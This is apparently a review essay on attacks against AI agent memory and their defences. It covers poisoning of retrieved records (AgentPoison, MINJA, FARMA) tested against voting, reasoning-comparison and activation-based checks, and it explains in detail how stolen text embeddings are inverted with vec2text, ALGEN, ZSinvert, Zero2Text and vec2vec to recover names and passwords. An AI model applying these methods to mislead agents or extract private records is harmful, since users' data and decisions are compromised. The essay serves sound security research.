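The attackers in these tests didn't know about DREAM. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an informed attacker could optimise records to stay stable under noise, but they consider this difficult under current threat models. It may not be difficult for an AgentPoison attacker, who already has the encoder and a sample of ordinary queries. The attacker needs little else to estimate R, and could add that estimate to the existing search for a trigger.

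### A vote among retrieved records

A system can also limit the influence of planted records after retrieving them. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) describes RobustRAG, which does this for document collections. RobustRAG splits the retrieved passages into groups and has an LLM answer the question from each group alone, so a planted passage can corrupt only its own group's answer. It then combines the answers.

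Suppose the agent retrieves five records, puts each in its own group, and takes a majority vote. If two records are planted and the three clean ones support the right answer, the right answer wins three to two. With three planted records, the right answer loses, and with five, every vote comes from a planted record. AgentPoison is designed to produce this last outcome and did so for nearly all triggered queries on EHRAgent.

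RobustRAG's guarantee holds only if the number of planted passages is limited. If there are m, they can affect at most m groups. A simple rule would accept only answers that more than m groups support. Planted passages alone could then never get a false answer accepted, and the right answer would be accepted whenever more than m unaffected groups supported it. With five groups, this can work for m up to 2. The guarantee doesn't depend on the wording of the planted text, so an attacker who knows about the defence still has to plant more passages to defeat it.

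Counting answers is harder in practice than in this example, because an LLM writes free text. "Mount Everest" and "Sagarmatha" are names for the same mountain, so the system has to recognise when differently worded answers agree. RobustRAG offers two aggregation methods for this.

Voting works better for an encyclopedia than for a personal memory. A user may mention an allergy only once, and the other four retrieved records may have nothing to do with it. A rule that requires three supporting records would then discard a true and important memory. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that even searches of document collections often return too few relevant passages for such a majority.

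Separating the records also stops the model from combining them. That should make split claims less effective, but it would interfere with ordinary tasks that need information from two records. It also takes more computation, because five groups require five LLM answers, which the system must then combine into one. *RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) criticises RobustRAG for this overhead.

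### Comparing lines of reasoning

A-MemGuard (Wei et al., 2025) has the LLM reason separately from each retrieved record, then removes records whose reasoning differs too much from the rest. In MINJA's patient swap, legitimate records would lead the agent to look up the patient named in the question, so a record that led it to another patient would stand out. A-MemGuard also stores detected failures as lessons that help the agent correct later actions.

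This worked well in some of Liu and colleagues' tests and poorly in others. A-MemGuard stopped MINJA completely on MIMIC-III, but on StrategyQA the attack still succeeded in 68.57% of cases. AgentPoison caused the final harm in 65.24% of cases on eICU but only 12.12% on MIMIC-III. The vote can't explain the whole difference, because when there was no defence, every fetched record had been planted on both datasets.

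*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives a much better figure for A-MemGuard, with over 95% of attacks stopped and throughput about 15% lower. But the survey credits the method to other authors and describes a check on memory updates rather than on retrieved records, so I would give more weight to the direct tests.

Torres and colleagues object that this comparison can't work for memories that hold facts, because a fact contains no line of reasoning. The agent could still work out what each fact implies for the task, much as *MemForm* does when it adapts A-MemGuard by constructing a line of reasoning from each record. But this only partly answers the objection. If one record gives a colleague's new address and the other four concern meetings, the agent has nothing to compare the address with. If the other four give the old address, a genuine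 update looks just as abnormal as a false one. *MemForm*'s version also has to skip the comparison when there is only one record.

Many similar forgeries can also skew the comparison in the attacker's favour. FARMA's ten follow-up notes are meant to make the forged reasoning look like the norm. Against A-MemGuard, FARMA still succeeded in 100% of trials on the health records agent, whether A-MemGuard used simple rules or an LLM judge. Success fell only from 52% to 46% on the question-answering agent and from 48% to 38% on the shopping agent.

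However, Karamchandani and colleagues apparently put the forged notes into an otherwise empty memory. A-MemGuard then had no genuine reasoning to compare them with, and even three forged notes would have formed the majority. A test with hundreds of genuine notes would show whether ten follow-up notes are enough to overturn a real consensus. Legitimate records reduced MINJA's success on MIMIC-III, which suggests that ten might not be enough.

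### Checking the answer or the action

The last chance to catch poisoning comes after the model has read the planted text. RevPRAG, by Tan and colleagues, checks the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a prompt. A small neural network compresses the activations from every layer at the prompt's last token, and RevPRAG compares the result with labelled examples, 100 by default. If the most similar example led to a poisoned answer, RevPRAG flags the new answer too.

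On the Natural Questions dataset, RevPRAG detected 98.2% to 99.4% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.6% to 1.9% of correct ones. It doesn't change what the system retrieves, so it makes the system less useful only through these false alarms. The operator needs access to the model's activations to use it, and the five models in the tests were small, from GPT2-XL to Llama2-13B. The attackers knew the retriever but didn't try to imitate the activations of a correct answer.

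The questions were also about public facts, such as the name of the highest mountain. When a planted passage gives the wrong mountain, it conflicts with what the model learned in training, and RevPRAG may partly be detecting this conflict. A model doesn't know in advance how many playlists a user has, so a false number in a personal memory might not cause such a conflict.

Requesting confirmation before an action doesn't require the system to detect poison. Lin and colleagues describe PerMIT, which requests confirmation of the exact value when a tool is about to use information from the agent's surroundings. If the user is the one confirming, they could catch the false address in the GhostWriter example before the agent sends the message, provided they recognise it as wrong. A biased recommendation that involves no tool call wouldn't trigger the check.

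## How vec2text recovers a text from its embedding

The defences above protect an agent against false records, but not against an intruder who copies the stored embeddings to learn the contents of the genuine records. The company behind Cursor argued that this would be difficult because the known attacks needed access to the encoder and worked on short strings. Tests of vec2text, the attack Willison had in mind, indicate how much protection these two conditions offer.

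### Is there room for a text in an embedding?

For short texts, an embedding has far more space than it needs. Suppose an encoder has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Picking one of them takes log₂ 32,000, or about 15 bits, so a text of 32 tokens (roughly 25 words) needs at most

32 × 14.97 ≈ 480 bits.

An embedding of 768 numbers with 32 bits each occupies 768 × 32 = 24,576 bits, about 51 times as much.

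Size alone therefore doesn't prevent recovery, but other obstacles might. Developers train encoders to place similar texts close together, which doesn't require preserving the exact wording. An encoder might give two different texts the same embedding, and then no attack could tell them apart. John Morris, who led the work on vec2text, writes in The Gradient's *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?* that his experiments never produced such a pair. Even if every text has its own embedding, an attacker can't try them all, because there are about 10¹⁴⁴ possible sequences of 32 tokens.

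The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on length. For an embedding of d numbers with b bits each and a vocabulary of |V| tokens, the longest text that could always fit has

L ≤ d · b / log₂|V|

tokens, or about 1,640 in this example. Real capacity is lower. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, took one text at a time and searched for a single input vector that would make an LLM reproduce it. For a Llama model with one billion parameters, the formula allows about 1,931 tokens, but the longest book excerpts that the model reproduced almost perfectly had 512. With random words, the limit was 316, because a language model can't fill in any of the text by itself. An encoder's embeddings probably hold less than these vectors, which the researchers had optimised to store a text.

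### Guess, embed, correct

An earlier attack, by Song and Raghunathan (2020), recovered many of a text's words from its embedding but not their order. GEIA, an attack from 2023, uses a language model trained to write out the whole sentence. *ctELM* (Ondov, Chang and colleagues, 2026) explains that GEIA converts the embedding into the form of a token and feeds it to the model in place of the first token. The model then predicts the sentence token by token.

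Neither attack checks its answer. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, built vec2text around such a check. They define the attacker's goal as finding the text x̂ whose embedding is most similar to the stolen embedding e:

x̂ = arg maxₓ cos(φ(x), e),

where φ is the encoder. The attacker can embed any guess and see how close it comes, so even a wrong guess provides information. The attack works as follows:

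1. A first model, the inverter, reads e and writes a first guess, x⁽⁰⁾.
2. The attacker sends the current guess x⁽ᵗ⁾ to the encoder and gets back its embedding, ê⁽ᵗ⁾ = φ(x⁽ᵗ⁾).
3. A second model, the corrector, reads the stolen embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between the two, and the words of the guess. It then writes a new guess, x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds.

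Morris and colleagues write the update as

p(x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ | e) = Σ p(x⁽ᵗ⁾ | e) · p(x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ | e, x⁽ᵗ⁾, ê⁽ᵗ⁾),

where the sum runs over every possible previous guess x⁽ᵗ⁾. The last factor is the corrector's probability for the new guess, and the factor before it weights each previous guess by its own probability. No computer can go through every guess, so the simplest version of the attack follows only one. A stronger version uses beam search on whole guesses. It keeps b guesses, has the corrector write b new versions of each, embeds these b² candidates, and keeps the b closest to e.

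Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions, and the stolen embedding were (0.6, 0.8) and the guess's embedding (0.8, 0.6). Their cosine similarity is 0.96, and the stolen embedding minus the guess's is (−0.2, 0.2), so the next guess's embedding should have a lower first entry and a higher second one. The corrector has learned from many examples which changes in wording tend to have that effect.

Both models start from T5-base, a small language model, and have about 235 million parameters each. The corrector trains only on the inverter's first guesses, paired with the correct texts, but it can improve the same guess many times.

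In one example from the paper, vec2text reconstructs a sentence about the German artist Nabo Gass from its embedding. The first guess gets the name right, and the table shows the other details.

| Round | Born | Birthplace | Occupation | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | artist | 0.85 |
| 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
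| 4 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

The third guess lacked only a comma, and the fourth matched the original exactly. The second guess had a similarity of 0.99 even though it got the day and town wrong, so a high similarity doesn't guarantee that the facts are right. But if the similarity is exactly 1, the attacker can be practically certain of having the original text.

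Vec2text's accuracy depends much more on repeatedly checking its guesses against the target embedding than on its first guess. Morris and colleagues trained a second corrector that never saw the embedding of its own guess. After 50 rounds, it recovered only 4.2% of the texts exactly, compared with 52.0% for the standard corrector. When they replaced the inverter's first guess with random tokens, the attack still recovered 50.0% of the texts after 20 rounds, compared with 51.6% when it started from the inverter's guess.

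### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs the stolen vectors, black-box access to the encoder that produced them, and millions of training pairs, each a text and its embedding. The attacker can create these pairs by running public text through the encoder. Morris and colleagues used five million Wikipedia passages to attack GTR-base, an open encoder with 768 numbers per embedding. They used MS MARCO, a collection of web passages, to attack OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. At OpenAI's 2023 prices, embedding five million documents of 70 tokens each cost $35. Training their slowest model took about two days on four graphics processors.

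Recovering each text then requires more queries. With b = 8 and 50 rounds, the attack embeds up to 50 × 64 = 3,200 candidates. For 32-token texts, that is about 100,000 tokens, which cost one cent at the same price.

Vec2text requires access to the victim's encoder, but this requirement offers little protection if the encoder is public. Morris and colleagues consider such access realistic because so many developers rely on the same few models. A company that kept its own encoder private would be better protected against vec2text, though other attacks need no trained inverter.

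### Exact recovery at 32 tokens

The 92% in the paper's abstract is for GTR-base with 50 rounds and beam search. The test passages came from the same Wikipedia collection as the training data, and the researchers cut both to 32 tokens.

In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with the models Morris and colleagues had released. The table compares exact recovery in the two studies. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a reconstruction shares with the original, and token F1 measures the overlap in tokens regardless of order. Both use a scale from 0 to 100.

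| Attack | BLEU | Token F1 | Exact, original study | Exact, reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and Raghunathan | 0.3 | 51 | 0.0% | – |
| GEIA | 1.0 | 47 | 0.0% | – |
| vec2text, first guess only | 31.9 | 67 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| vec2text, 1 round | 50.7 | 80 | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| vec2text, 20 rounds | 83.9 | 96 | 40.2% | 58.2% |
| vec2text, 50 rounds | 85.4 | 97 | 40.6% | 59.1% |
| vec2text, 50 rounds and beam search | 97.3 | 99 | 92.0% | 94.0% |

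The reproduction confirms the main figure, but Seputis and colleagues trained no models of their own, so it doesn't show that another team could train an equally good attack. The exact-recovery rate without beam search is less certain, because the original study reports both 40.6% and 52.0% for 50 rounds, and the reproduction reports 59.1%. In both studies, beam search raises exact recovery much more than it raises BLEU, so it probably corrects small remaining errors in guesses that are already close.

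OpenAI's encoder was harder to invert. Morris and colleagues exactly recovered 60.9% of texts up to 32 tokens long. Seputis and colleagues couldn't check this figure because the inverter for that length was never made public. They instead used the inverter for texts of up to 128 tokens, which recovered only 4.8%.

They conclude that an inverter works best near the length it was trained on, but length can't be the whole explanation, since the same 128-token inverter did very well on Quora questions, which average only 16 tokens. One difference is that Quora questions are complete, while many of the 32-token test passages break off mid-sentence. An inverter trained mostly on complete passages may generate an ending for the unfinished sentence.

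### Longer texts and other subjects

Exact recovery becomes rare as texts get longer. On MS MARCO passages averaging 81 tokens, vec2text recovered 8.0% of the texts exactly from OpenAI's encoder in the original study and 8.1% in the reproduction. The reconstructions still contained most of the right words, with a token F1 of 84 in both studies.

Morris and colleagues also tried collections from other fields. The table gives their results for OpenAI's encoder, followed by those of the reproduction.

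| Collection | Average tokens | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora (questions) | 15.7 | 95.5 → 95.1 | 98.6 → 98.5 |
| Signal1M (news and tweets) | 23.7 | 80.7 → 57.7 | 92.5 → 80.1 |
| MS MARCO (web passages) | 72.1 | 59.6 → 58.1 | 86.1 → 84.9 |
| Climate-Fever (climate claims) | 73.4 | 44.9 → 54.8 | 82.6 → 80.5 |
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 94.7 | 32.7 → 14.7 | 72.7 → 53.0 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 127.4 | 22.8 → 8.6 | 59.5 → 42.7 |
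| TREC-News (news) | 128.0 | 14.5 → 7.9 | 51.5 → 36.4 |

The reproduction matches the original results on MS MARCO, the collection the inverter was trained on, but scores much lower on several others, particularly those with long texts. Seputis and colleagues suspect that the original study used different versions of the inverter. The original study also tested as few as 90 texts per collection, while they tested 200. For long texts on subjects the inverter wasn't trained on, the lower scores are probably the safer estimate of what the released attack can do.

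Song and Raghunathan's method reached a token F1 of 51 and a BLEU of only 0.3 on the 32-token passages, so it recovered about half the words but hardly any of the phrasing. A reconstruction of this quality may reveal the subject of a news article but not what it claims.

### Names and passwords

An attacker looking for private information may not need the whole text. Morris and colleagues tested this on clinical notes from a version of the MIMIC-III database in which other researchers had put fake names in place of the patients' real ones. They cut the notes to 32 tokens and kept only those with at least one name. Vec2text recovered 26.0% of the notes exactly from their GTR-base embeddings, but it recovered 94.2% of first names, 95.3% of last names and 89.2% of full names. The inverter's first guess recovered only 10.8% of full names.

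The attack recovered medical details less reliably. It did best on general words such as "arrived" or "transferred" and worst on specifics such as the word "hypoxic" or the time when ventilation stopped. In one example, it changed a surname from Arntson to Arpson, an error that an attacker might not notice. Still, a name in a hospital's database is sensitive even without a diagnosis, because it reveals that the person was a patient.

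Vec2text can recover some passwords, even though passwords, unlike names, often carry no meaning that an encoder might be expected to keep. Seputis and colleagues embedded 3,000 leaked passwords with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 and ran vec2text on them. The 128-token inverter, which had not been trained on passwords, recovered 36% of the easy ones, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. The attack on GTR-base recovered none. An agent that saves a login in its memory could therefore expose it through the embedding alone, at least with some encoders. However, each test embedded a password by itself, and recovering one from a longer record might be harder.

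### Newer commercial encoders

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained vec2text from scratch on about 8.8 million MS MARCO passages of up to 128 tokens. They attacked GTR-base and two commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. They tested the attack on five categories of 800 texts, with each text 60 to 80 characters long. The attack ran for up to five rounds and followed one guess at a time. The table shows the share of texts the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

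| Texts | GTR-base | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 47.4% | 31.6% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| Paraphrased general instructions | 8.1% | 19.8% | 12.6% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

The health-related texts are chatbot requests that contain words such as "doctor" or "symptom", so the 47.4% can't be applied to patient records. With 800 texts per category, the gap between 47.4% and 24.5% is far too large to be explained by which texts happened to be chosen. Elaasar and Lopes suggest that repetitive phrasing may have helped. Many health questions start in the same few ways, so a model that has learned these openings has less to recover from the embedding, though it still has to recover the name of the disease. Kuratov and colleagues' experiments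 are consistent with this, since predictable texts took up less of a vector's capacity than random words.

Many of the inexact reconstructions were close in meaning to the original text, but not always close enough to trust. For example, vec2text reconstructed a question about the early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults as a question about its symptoms and treatment.

The inverters recovered more texts from the two commercial encoders' embeddings than from GTR-base's in every category, but this doesn't prove that the commercial encoders are inherently less private. The inverter for text-embedding-3-small was trained for 136,772 steps, against 45,592 for mistral-embed and 34,194 for GTR-base. The encoders rank in the same order by exact recovery and by embedding size. Each inverter was trained only once, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the encoder, its embedding size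 and the training.

The low rates for code give some support to Cursor's claim that its index would be hard to invert. However, the snippets were very short, and Elaasar and Lopes tested only one attack, which used an inverter trained on web text, whereas an attacker trying to recover code would train the inverter on code.

### Why 47.4% is compatible with 92%

The newer study reports much lower recovery rates for vec2text than Morris and colleagues did. The main reason must be that the two teams ran the attack differently and chose different texts, because the newer study's rates for GTR-base, the encoder behind the 92%, are even lower than its rates for the newer encoders.

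| | Morris and colleagues | Elaasar and Lopes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recovery from GTR-base | 92.0% | 6.0% to 14.8% |
| Test texts | Wikipedia passages cut to 32 tokens | Five kinds of text, 60 to 80 characters |
| Training texts | The same collection, cut to 32 tokens | Web passages of up to 128 tokens |
| Passes through the training data | 100 | 2 |
| Rounds of correction | 50 | Up to 5 |
| Guesses kept in each round | Up to 8 | 1 |

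Each of these differences except the shorter test texts probably favours Morris and colleagues. In their tests, 50 rounds without beam search recovered 40.6% of the texts and one round recovered none, so five rounds without it would have fallen far short of 92% even on their passages. The mismatch between training and test texts may matter as much, since Seputis and colleagues got only 4.8% when they used the 128-token inverter on 32-token texts. Nobody has changed these settings one at a time on the same texts, so how much of the gap each explains is unknown.

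The 92% figure comes from an attack trained on the kind of text being recovered, with a thorough search. The 47.4% figure comes from an attack that used less compute, on texts from a different source. An attacker could probably recover more than 47.4% from text-embedding-3-small by running more rounds with beam search, although Elaasar and Lopes didn't test this.

### What length means for memory records

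None of these studies inverted an agent's actual memory records, but their results suggest that Mem0's single-fact records are likely targets. The rule that invoices go to the accounts department before payment, for example, has about a dozen tokens, well within the range where vec2text can recover whole texts. The extraction step sometimes kept poison out of Mem0, but it also produces the short records that are easiest to invert. Mem0's LLM rewords what it stores, which gives little protection. In Elaasar and Lopes's test, paraphrasing the general instructions reduced exact recovery from text-embedding-3-small only from 24.5% to 19.8%, and an attacker who recovers the paraphrase still learns the private fact.

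A-MEM stores the full text of an interaction in a note with a single embedding, so a note can easily run to hundreds of tokens. Ondov and colleagues tested vec2text on clinical trial summaries averaging 304 tokens. The reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.70 to the originals, which rose to 0.77 after vec2text was trained further on such summaries. This suggests that an attacker learns the topic and some of the content but not the exact wording. *Rep2Text* (2025) found a similar pattern when recovering text from an LLM's internal representations rather than from retrieval embeddings. At 256 tokens, most of the wording was lost but the broad topic survived.

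Some of this loss comes from the attack rather than the embedding. In *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025), a different method scored a token F1 of about 50 at every length from 16 to 128 tokens. A better attack might therefore recover more from long records than vec2text does.

Splitting a long record into parts also makes it easier to invert. When Ondov and colleagues embedded each section of a summary separately and joined the reconstructions, the similarity rose from 0.70 to 0.82 with no further training. Developers often split and embed documents this way so that a search can find the relevant passage.

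An attacker can recover only text that went into the embedding. EHRAgent searches its memory by question, so an embedding of the question reveals nothing about the stored code or the answer. But the question is short enough for vec2text to recover, and it may contain a patient's number and the reason someone looked the patient up.

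## Inversion with few or no training pairs

Vec2text needs millions of texts paired with their embeddings, and new training for each encoder, as in the tests by Elaasar and Lopes. An attacker who has stolen only vectors and can't query the encoder can't make these pairs.

*Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024), or TEIA, was an early attempt to reduce the number of training pairs needed. It uses a small set of leaked pairs to train a substitute for the victim's encoder, so the attacker never queries the real one. Chen and colleagues say it needs 8,000 pairs. Later attacks need fewer pairs or none, but they usually recover the substance of a text rather than its exact words.

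### A map between two embedding spaces

Two encoders turn the same text into different lists of numbers, often of different lengths. But texts that are close together under one encoder are usually close together under the other, so a fairly simple conversion between the two may exist. Chen and colleagues based their attack, ALGEN, on this idea. The attacker trains a generator to turn embeddings from their own encoder back into text, which takes only public text (150,000 samples in the paper's tests) and three hours on one graphics processor. The same generator works against any victim whose embeddings the attacker can convert.

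The conversion is a matrix W, which the attacker computes from b known pairs. Let vᵢ be the victim's embedding of known text i, written as a row of m numbers, and aᵢ the attacker's embedding of the same text, a row of n numbers. The attacker looks for the W that makes the total squared error as small as possible:

J(W) = Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − vᵢW‖².

Stack the rows vᵢ into a matrix V and the rows aᵢ into a matrix A. At the minimum, the derivative of J is zero:

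−2Vᵀ(A − VW) = 0, so VᵀVW = VᵀA.

If VᵀV has an inverse, the solution is

W = (VᵀV)⁻¹VᵀA.

To attack a stolen embedding v, the attacker computes vW and gives the result to the generator.

Suppose both encoders produce only two numbers, and the attacker knows two texts. The victim's encoder places them at (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the attacker's encoder places them at (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The first pair fixes the first row of W as (0, 1). The second pair requires

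0.6 × (0, 1) + 0.8 × r = (0.8, 0.6),

so the second row r must be (1, 0). This W simply swaps the two numbers, and it converts a stolen embedding at (0.8, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.8).

Two pairs are enough here because the victim's two vectors point in different directions. With only the first pair, r could be anything and the inverse in the formula wouldn't exist. A common substitute, the pseudo-inverse, picks the smallest W that fits, which sets r to (0, 0). The stolen embedding then becomes (0, 0.8), which points in the same direction as the attacker's embedding of the one known text. W maps every other stolen embedding with a positive first entry to that same direction.

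An attacker needs many more pairs for a real encoder. OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 produces 1,536 numbers and text-embedding-3-large produces 3,072, so the attacker needs at least that many independent pairs to determine W completely. The main ALGEN tests used no more than 1,000 pairs. With so few, infinitely many maps fit the known pairs perfectly, and the attacker has to hope that the chosen one also works for other texts.

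### From one pair to a thousand

Chen and colleagues tested ALGEN on 200 texts from MultiHPLT, the collection of web text that also supplied the generator's training data. They measured recovery with Rouge-L, which gives a score from 0 to 100 based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed.

| Known pairs | Rouge-L |
|---|---|
| None (random vectors) | 7.09 |
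| 1 | About 10 |
| 30 | Over 20 |
| 1,000 | 38.27 to 45.75, depending on the encoder |
| 2,000 to 8,000 | Little further gain |
| No conversion needed (the attacker's own embeddings) | 54.16 |

With 1,000 training pairs, the attack scored about 41 on both OpenAI encoders. Vec2text, trained on the same number of pairs, scored below 20 on every encoder tested.

The abstract says a single pair is enough for a "partially successful" attack, which is generous. If the attacker uses the pseudo-inverse, every converted embedding is a multiple of the same vector, as in the example above. The generator then receives no information about the target except its similarity to the known text. A score of 10, compared with 7 for random vectors, probably reflects words that are common throughout the collection.

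The high scores for 1,000 pairs may also be partly due to the text collection. One text that ALGEN recovered word for word is a standard TripAdvisor notice, which presumably appears on thousands of web pages, so the generator may have seen it in training. On English passages from mMARCO, a collection of web passages for search research, scores were only 19 to 29, even with a generator trained on that collection. The generator scored 54.47 on the same collection when given the attacker's own embeddings, so the conversion must have caused most of the loss. Chen and colleagues consider the generator the likely bottleneck, which fits the MultiHPLT results better than the mMARCO results. An agent's memory contains little standard web text, so the lower mMARCO scores are probably a better indication of how much an attacker could recover from it.

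Names and dates were particularly hard to recover. For OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the F1 score was 34 out of 100 for organisations, 16 for places and 14 for dates. F1 penalises missing and invented items.

An attacker who can't query the encoder needs leaked pairs. They might also get pairs by adding text to the memory, as poisoning attacks do, although nobody seems to have tested this. Someone who has emailed a victim's assistant knows the text of some of its records. If they later steal the vectors and can use timestamps to match them to those emails, each match is a known pair. This would work best with a memory that stores text word for word.

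### Searching with a language model

ZSinvert, the method from *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, needs no known pairs. It instead uses an LLM to write candidate texts and the victim's encoder to compare them with the stolen embedding:

1. The attacker gives the LLM an open-ended prompt, and the LLM proposes likely next words for several partial texts. The attacker embeds each extended text and keeps those most similar to the stolen embedding. Repeating this produces a rough draft.
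2. The LLM paraphrases the draft over several rounds, while the similarity score again decides which versions survive.
3. A correction model improves the result. The attacker trains it once and can reuse it against other encoders, whereas vec2text's corrector works for only one.

Suppose the stolen embedding is (0.6, 0.8) and the LLM proposes three words to follow "The". The text's embedding is (1, 0) with "meeting", (0, 1) with "weather" and (0.8, 0.6) with "invoice". Their similarities to the stolen embedding are 0.60, 0.80 and 0.96, so the search continues with "invoice". The LLM keeps the text readable, and selecting by similarity moves it towards the right subject. A first word is a weak guide to a whole message, so later rounds of paraphrasing are needed to repair a bad start.

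ZSinvert's token F1 of about 50 is far below the 97 that vec2text reached on 32-token passages without beam search. Yet in a test on public Enron emails, an LLM judged that more than 80% of the reconstructed emails leaked at least some information about the originals, for every encoder tested.

This criterion is lenient, because a reconstruction that reveals only that an email concerned energy trades counts as much as one that gives the price and the buyer's name. The 80% is therefore the share of emails about which an attacker would learn something, and the share of the content that leaked may be much smaller.

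### A map that improves during the attack

ZSinvert embeds its candidates with the victim's encoder. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, reduce these queries by having a local encoder examine the candidates first. As in ALGEN, a matrix connects the two embedding spaces, but it runs in the opposite direction, from the attacker's space to the victim's. The attacker has no known pairs at the start and collects them along the way:

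1. A small LLM proposes up to 1,000 next tokens for a partial sentence, leaving out tokens that are too similar to one another.
2. The attacker's own encoder embeds the extended sentences, and the current matrix W converts these embeddings to the victim's space.
3. The attacker sends only the most promising sentences to the victim's encoder. Each reply is a new known pair.
4. The attacker recalculates W from all the pairs so far, scores the candidates again, and keeps the ten best sentences for the next round.

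The score combines the LLM's estimate of how likely the wording is with the similarity to the stolen embedding. The similarity gets more weight as W becomes more accurate. The process stops at 32 tokens or when the LLM ends the sentence.

In the first rounds, there are far fewer pairs than dimensions, so ALGEN's formula would have no inverse. Zero2Text uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large entries in W:

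W = (EᵀE + λI)⁻¹EᵀF.

E holds the attacker's embeddings of the queried sentences, F holds the victim's embeddings of the same sentences, and I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists when λ is positive. Suppose embeddings were single numbers and the attacker knew one pair, 1 in their own space and 0.8 in the victim's. With Kim and colleagues' λ of 0.1, W is 0.8 / 1.1, or about 0.73. With ten such pairs, it is 8 / 10.1, or about 0.79. The penalty shrinks W less as pairs accumulate.

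The number of queries falls from round to round. The attacker sends 150 sentences in the first round, and the limit then shrinks by a fifth each time, from 40 to 32 to 26 and so on. If this limit applies to each of the ten sentences separately, the total is about

150 + 10 × (40 + 32 + 25.6 + …) ≈ 2,150,

which is close to the reported average of 2,180 sentences, or 13,880 tokens, per target text. Vec2text sent 3,144 sentences and 82,600 tokens per target in the same comparison. ALGEN sent 1,000 sentences once and could then attack any number of targets.

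To invert a stolen memory of 10,000 records, Zero2Text would have to embed about 21.8 million sentences. This would cost about $14 at the 2023 price that Morris and colleagues paid for OpenAI's encoder. The volume of requests is a bigger obstacle than the price, because the encoder's operator might notice or limit it.

Kim and colleagues tested Zero2Text on general web passages and medical abstracts. It scored a Rouge-L of 17 to 26, compared with 14 to 16 for ALGEN. ALGEN's known pairs came from a different collection than the targets, which is realistic if the attacker doesn't know what the store contains. With a stronger local encoder, Zero2Text reached 29.

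Vec2text scored below 10, but it had only 1,000 pairs for training instead of millions. Kim and colleagues took this limit from the ALGEN experiments, which assume that only a few pairs have leaked. However, Zero2Text's attacker can query the victim's encoder, so they could also make millions of pairs from public text. Five million pairs cost Morris and colleagues $35. The comparison therefore shows that Zero2Text is better when the attacker has few pairs and no time for training, but not that it is better than a fully trained vec2text.

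*Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) describes a method that reconstructs text without querying the embedding model. Masked diffusion starts with a blank text and fills in the words over several passes. Xiao lists ALGEN among the methods that repeatedly embed their guesses, but ALGEN makes no further queries once it has its map.

### Translation without paired texts

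All of these attacks rely on the victim's encoder or on texts known to match some of its embeddings. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang et al., 2025) assumes an attacker who has neither. The attacker has a large set of vectors from an unknown encoder and knows only that they represent, say, English text. The paper's method, vec2vec, translates the vectors into the space of an encoder the attacker can run.

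Inversion without training pairs can work if different encoders arrange texts in much the same way, for example by placing invoices near contracts and far from recipes. Jha and colleagues conjecture that encoders trained for the same purpose converge on a common structure. The attacker embeds unrelated texts with their own encoder and trains a neural network to align the resulting vectors with those from the target encoder. The network converts vectors from either encoder into a shared intermediate form, then into the other encoder's space.

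Without pairs, the attacker can't check whether any single translation is right, so the training uses indirect conditions. A second network learns to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translator trains until the two are hard to tell apart. A translator could meet this condition and still put invoices where recipes belong, as long as the overall distribution of vectors looked right. Two further conditions make that harder. Translating a vector to the other space and back must return roughly the original, and similarities between vectors must stay about the same, so two records with a cosine similarity of 0.96 must still have about 0.96 after translation. In one test by Jha and colleagues, the translator found the right match for 91% of texts with both conditions, and for almost none when they removed either one.

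Most translators were trained on a million vectors from each of two encoders, which had embedded different passages of Natural Questions. In tests on new passages, a translation passed if it was closer to the correct embedding than to any of 8,191 others. For the main text encoders, 82% to 100% of translations passed. On hospital notes, only 1% to 60% passed when the two encoders were built on different underlying models.

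The attacker can extract information from a translated vector in two ways. The simpler one is to embed a list of possible topics and see which are nearest to the vector. For the hospital notes, Jha and colleagues used 2,673 disease descriptions and counted a success if at least one of the ten nearest applied to the patient. This succeeded for 9% to 36% of the notes when the two encoders were built on different underlying models, and for 36% to 90% when they were built on the same one. In every same-model case, however, using the stolen vectors without translation worked better, so vec2vec is mainly useful against an encoder built on a different model from the attacker's.

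The other way is to run ZSinvert on the translated vectors. It can query the attacker's encoder as often as necessary without the victim seeing the queries. With the best combination of encoders, the reconstructions leaked information about 80% of 50 Enron emails, by the same yes-or-no test as before. An email announcing that an expense report was ready for approval was reconstructed as a sentence about an upcoming expense statement.

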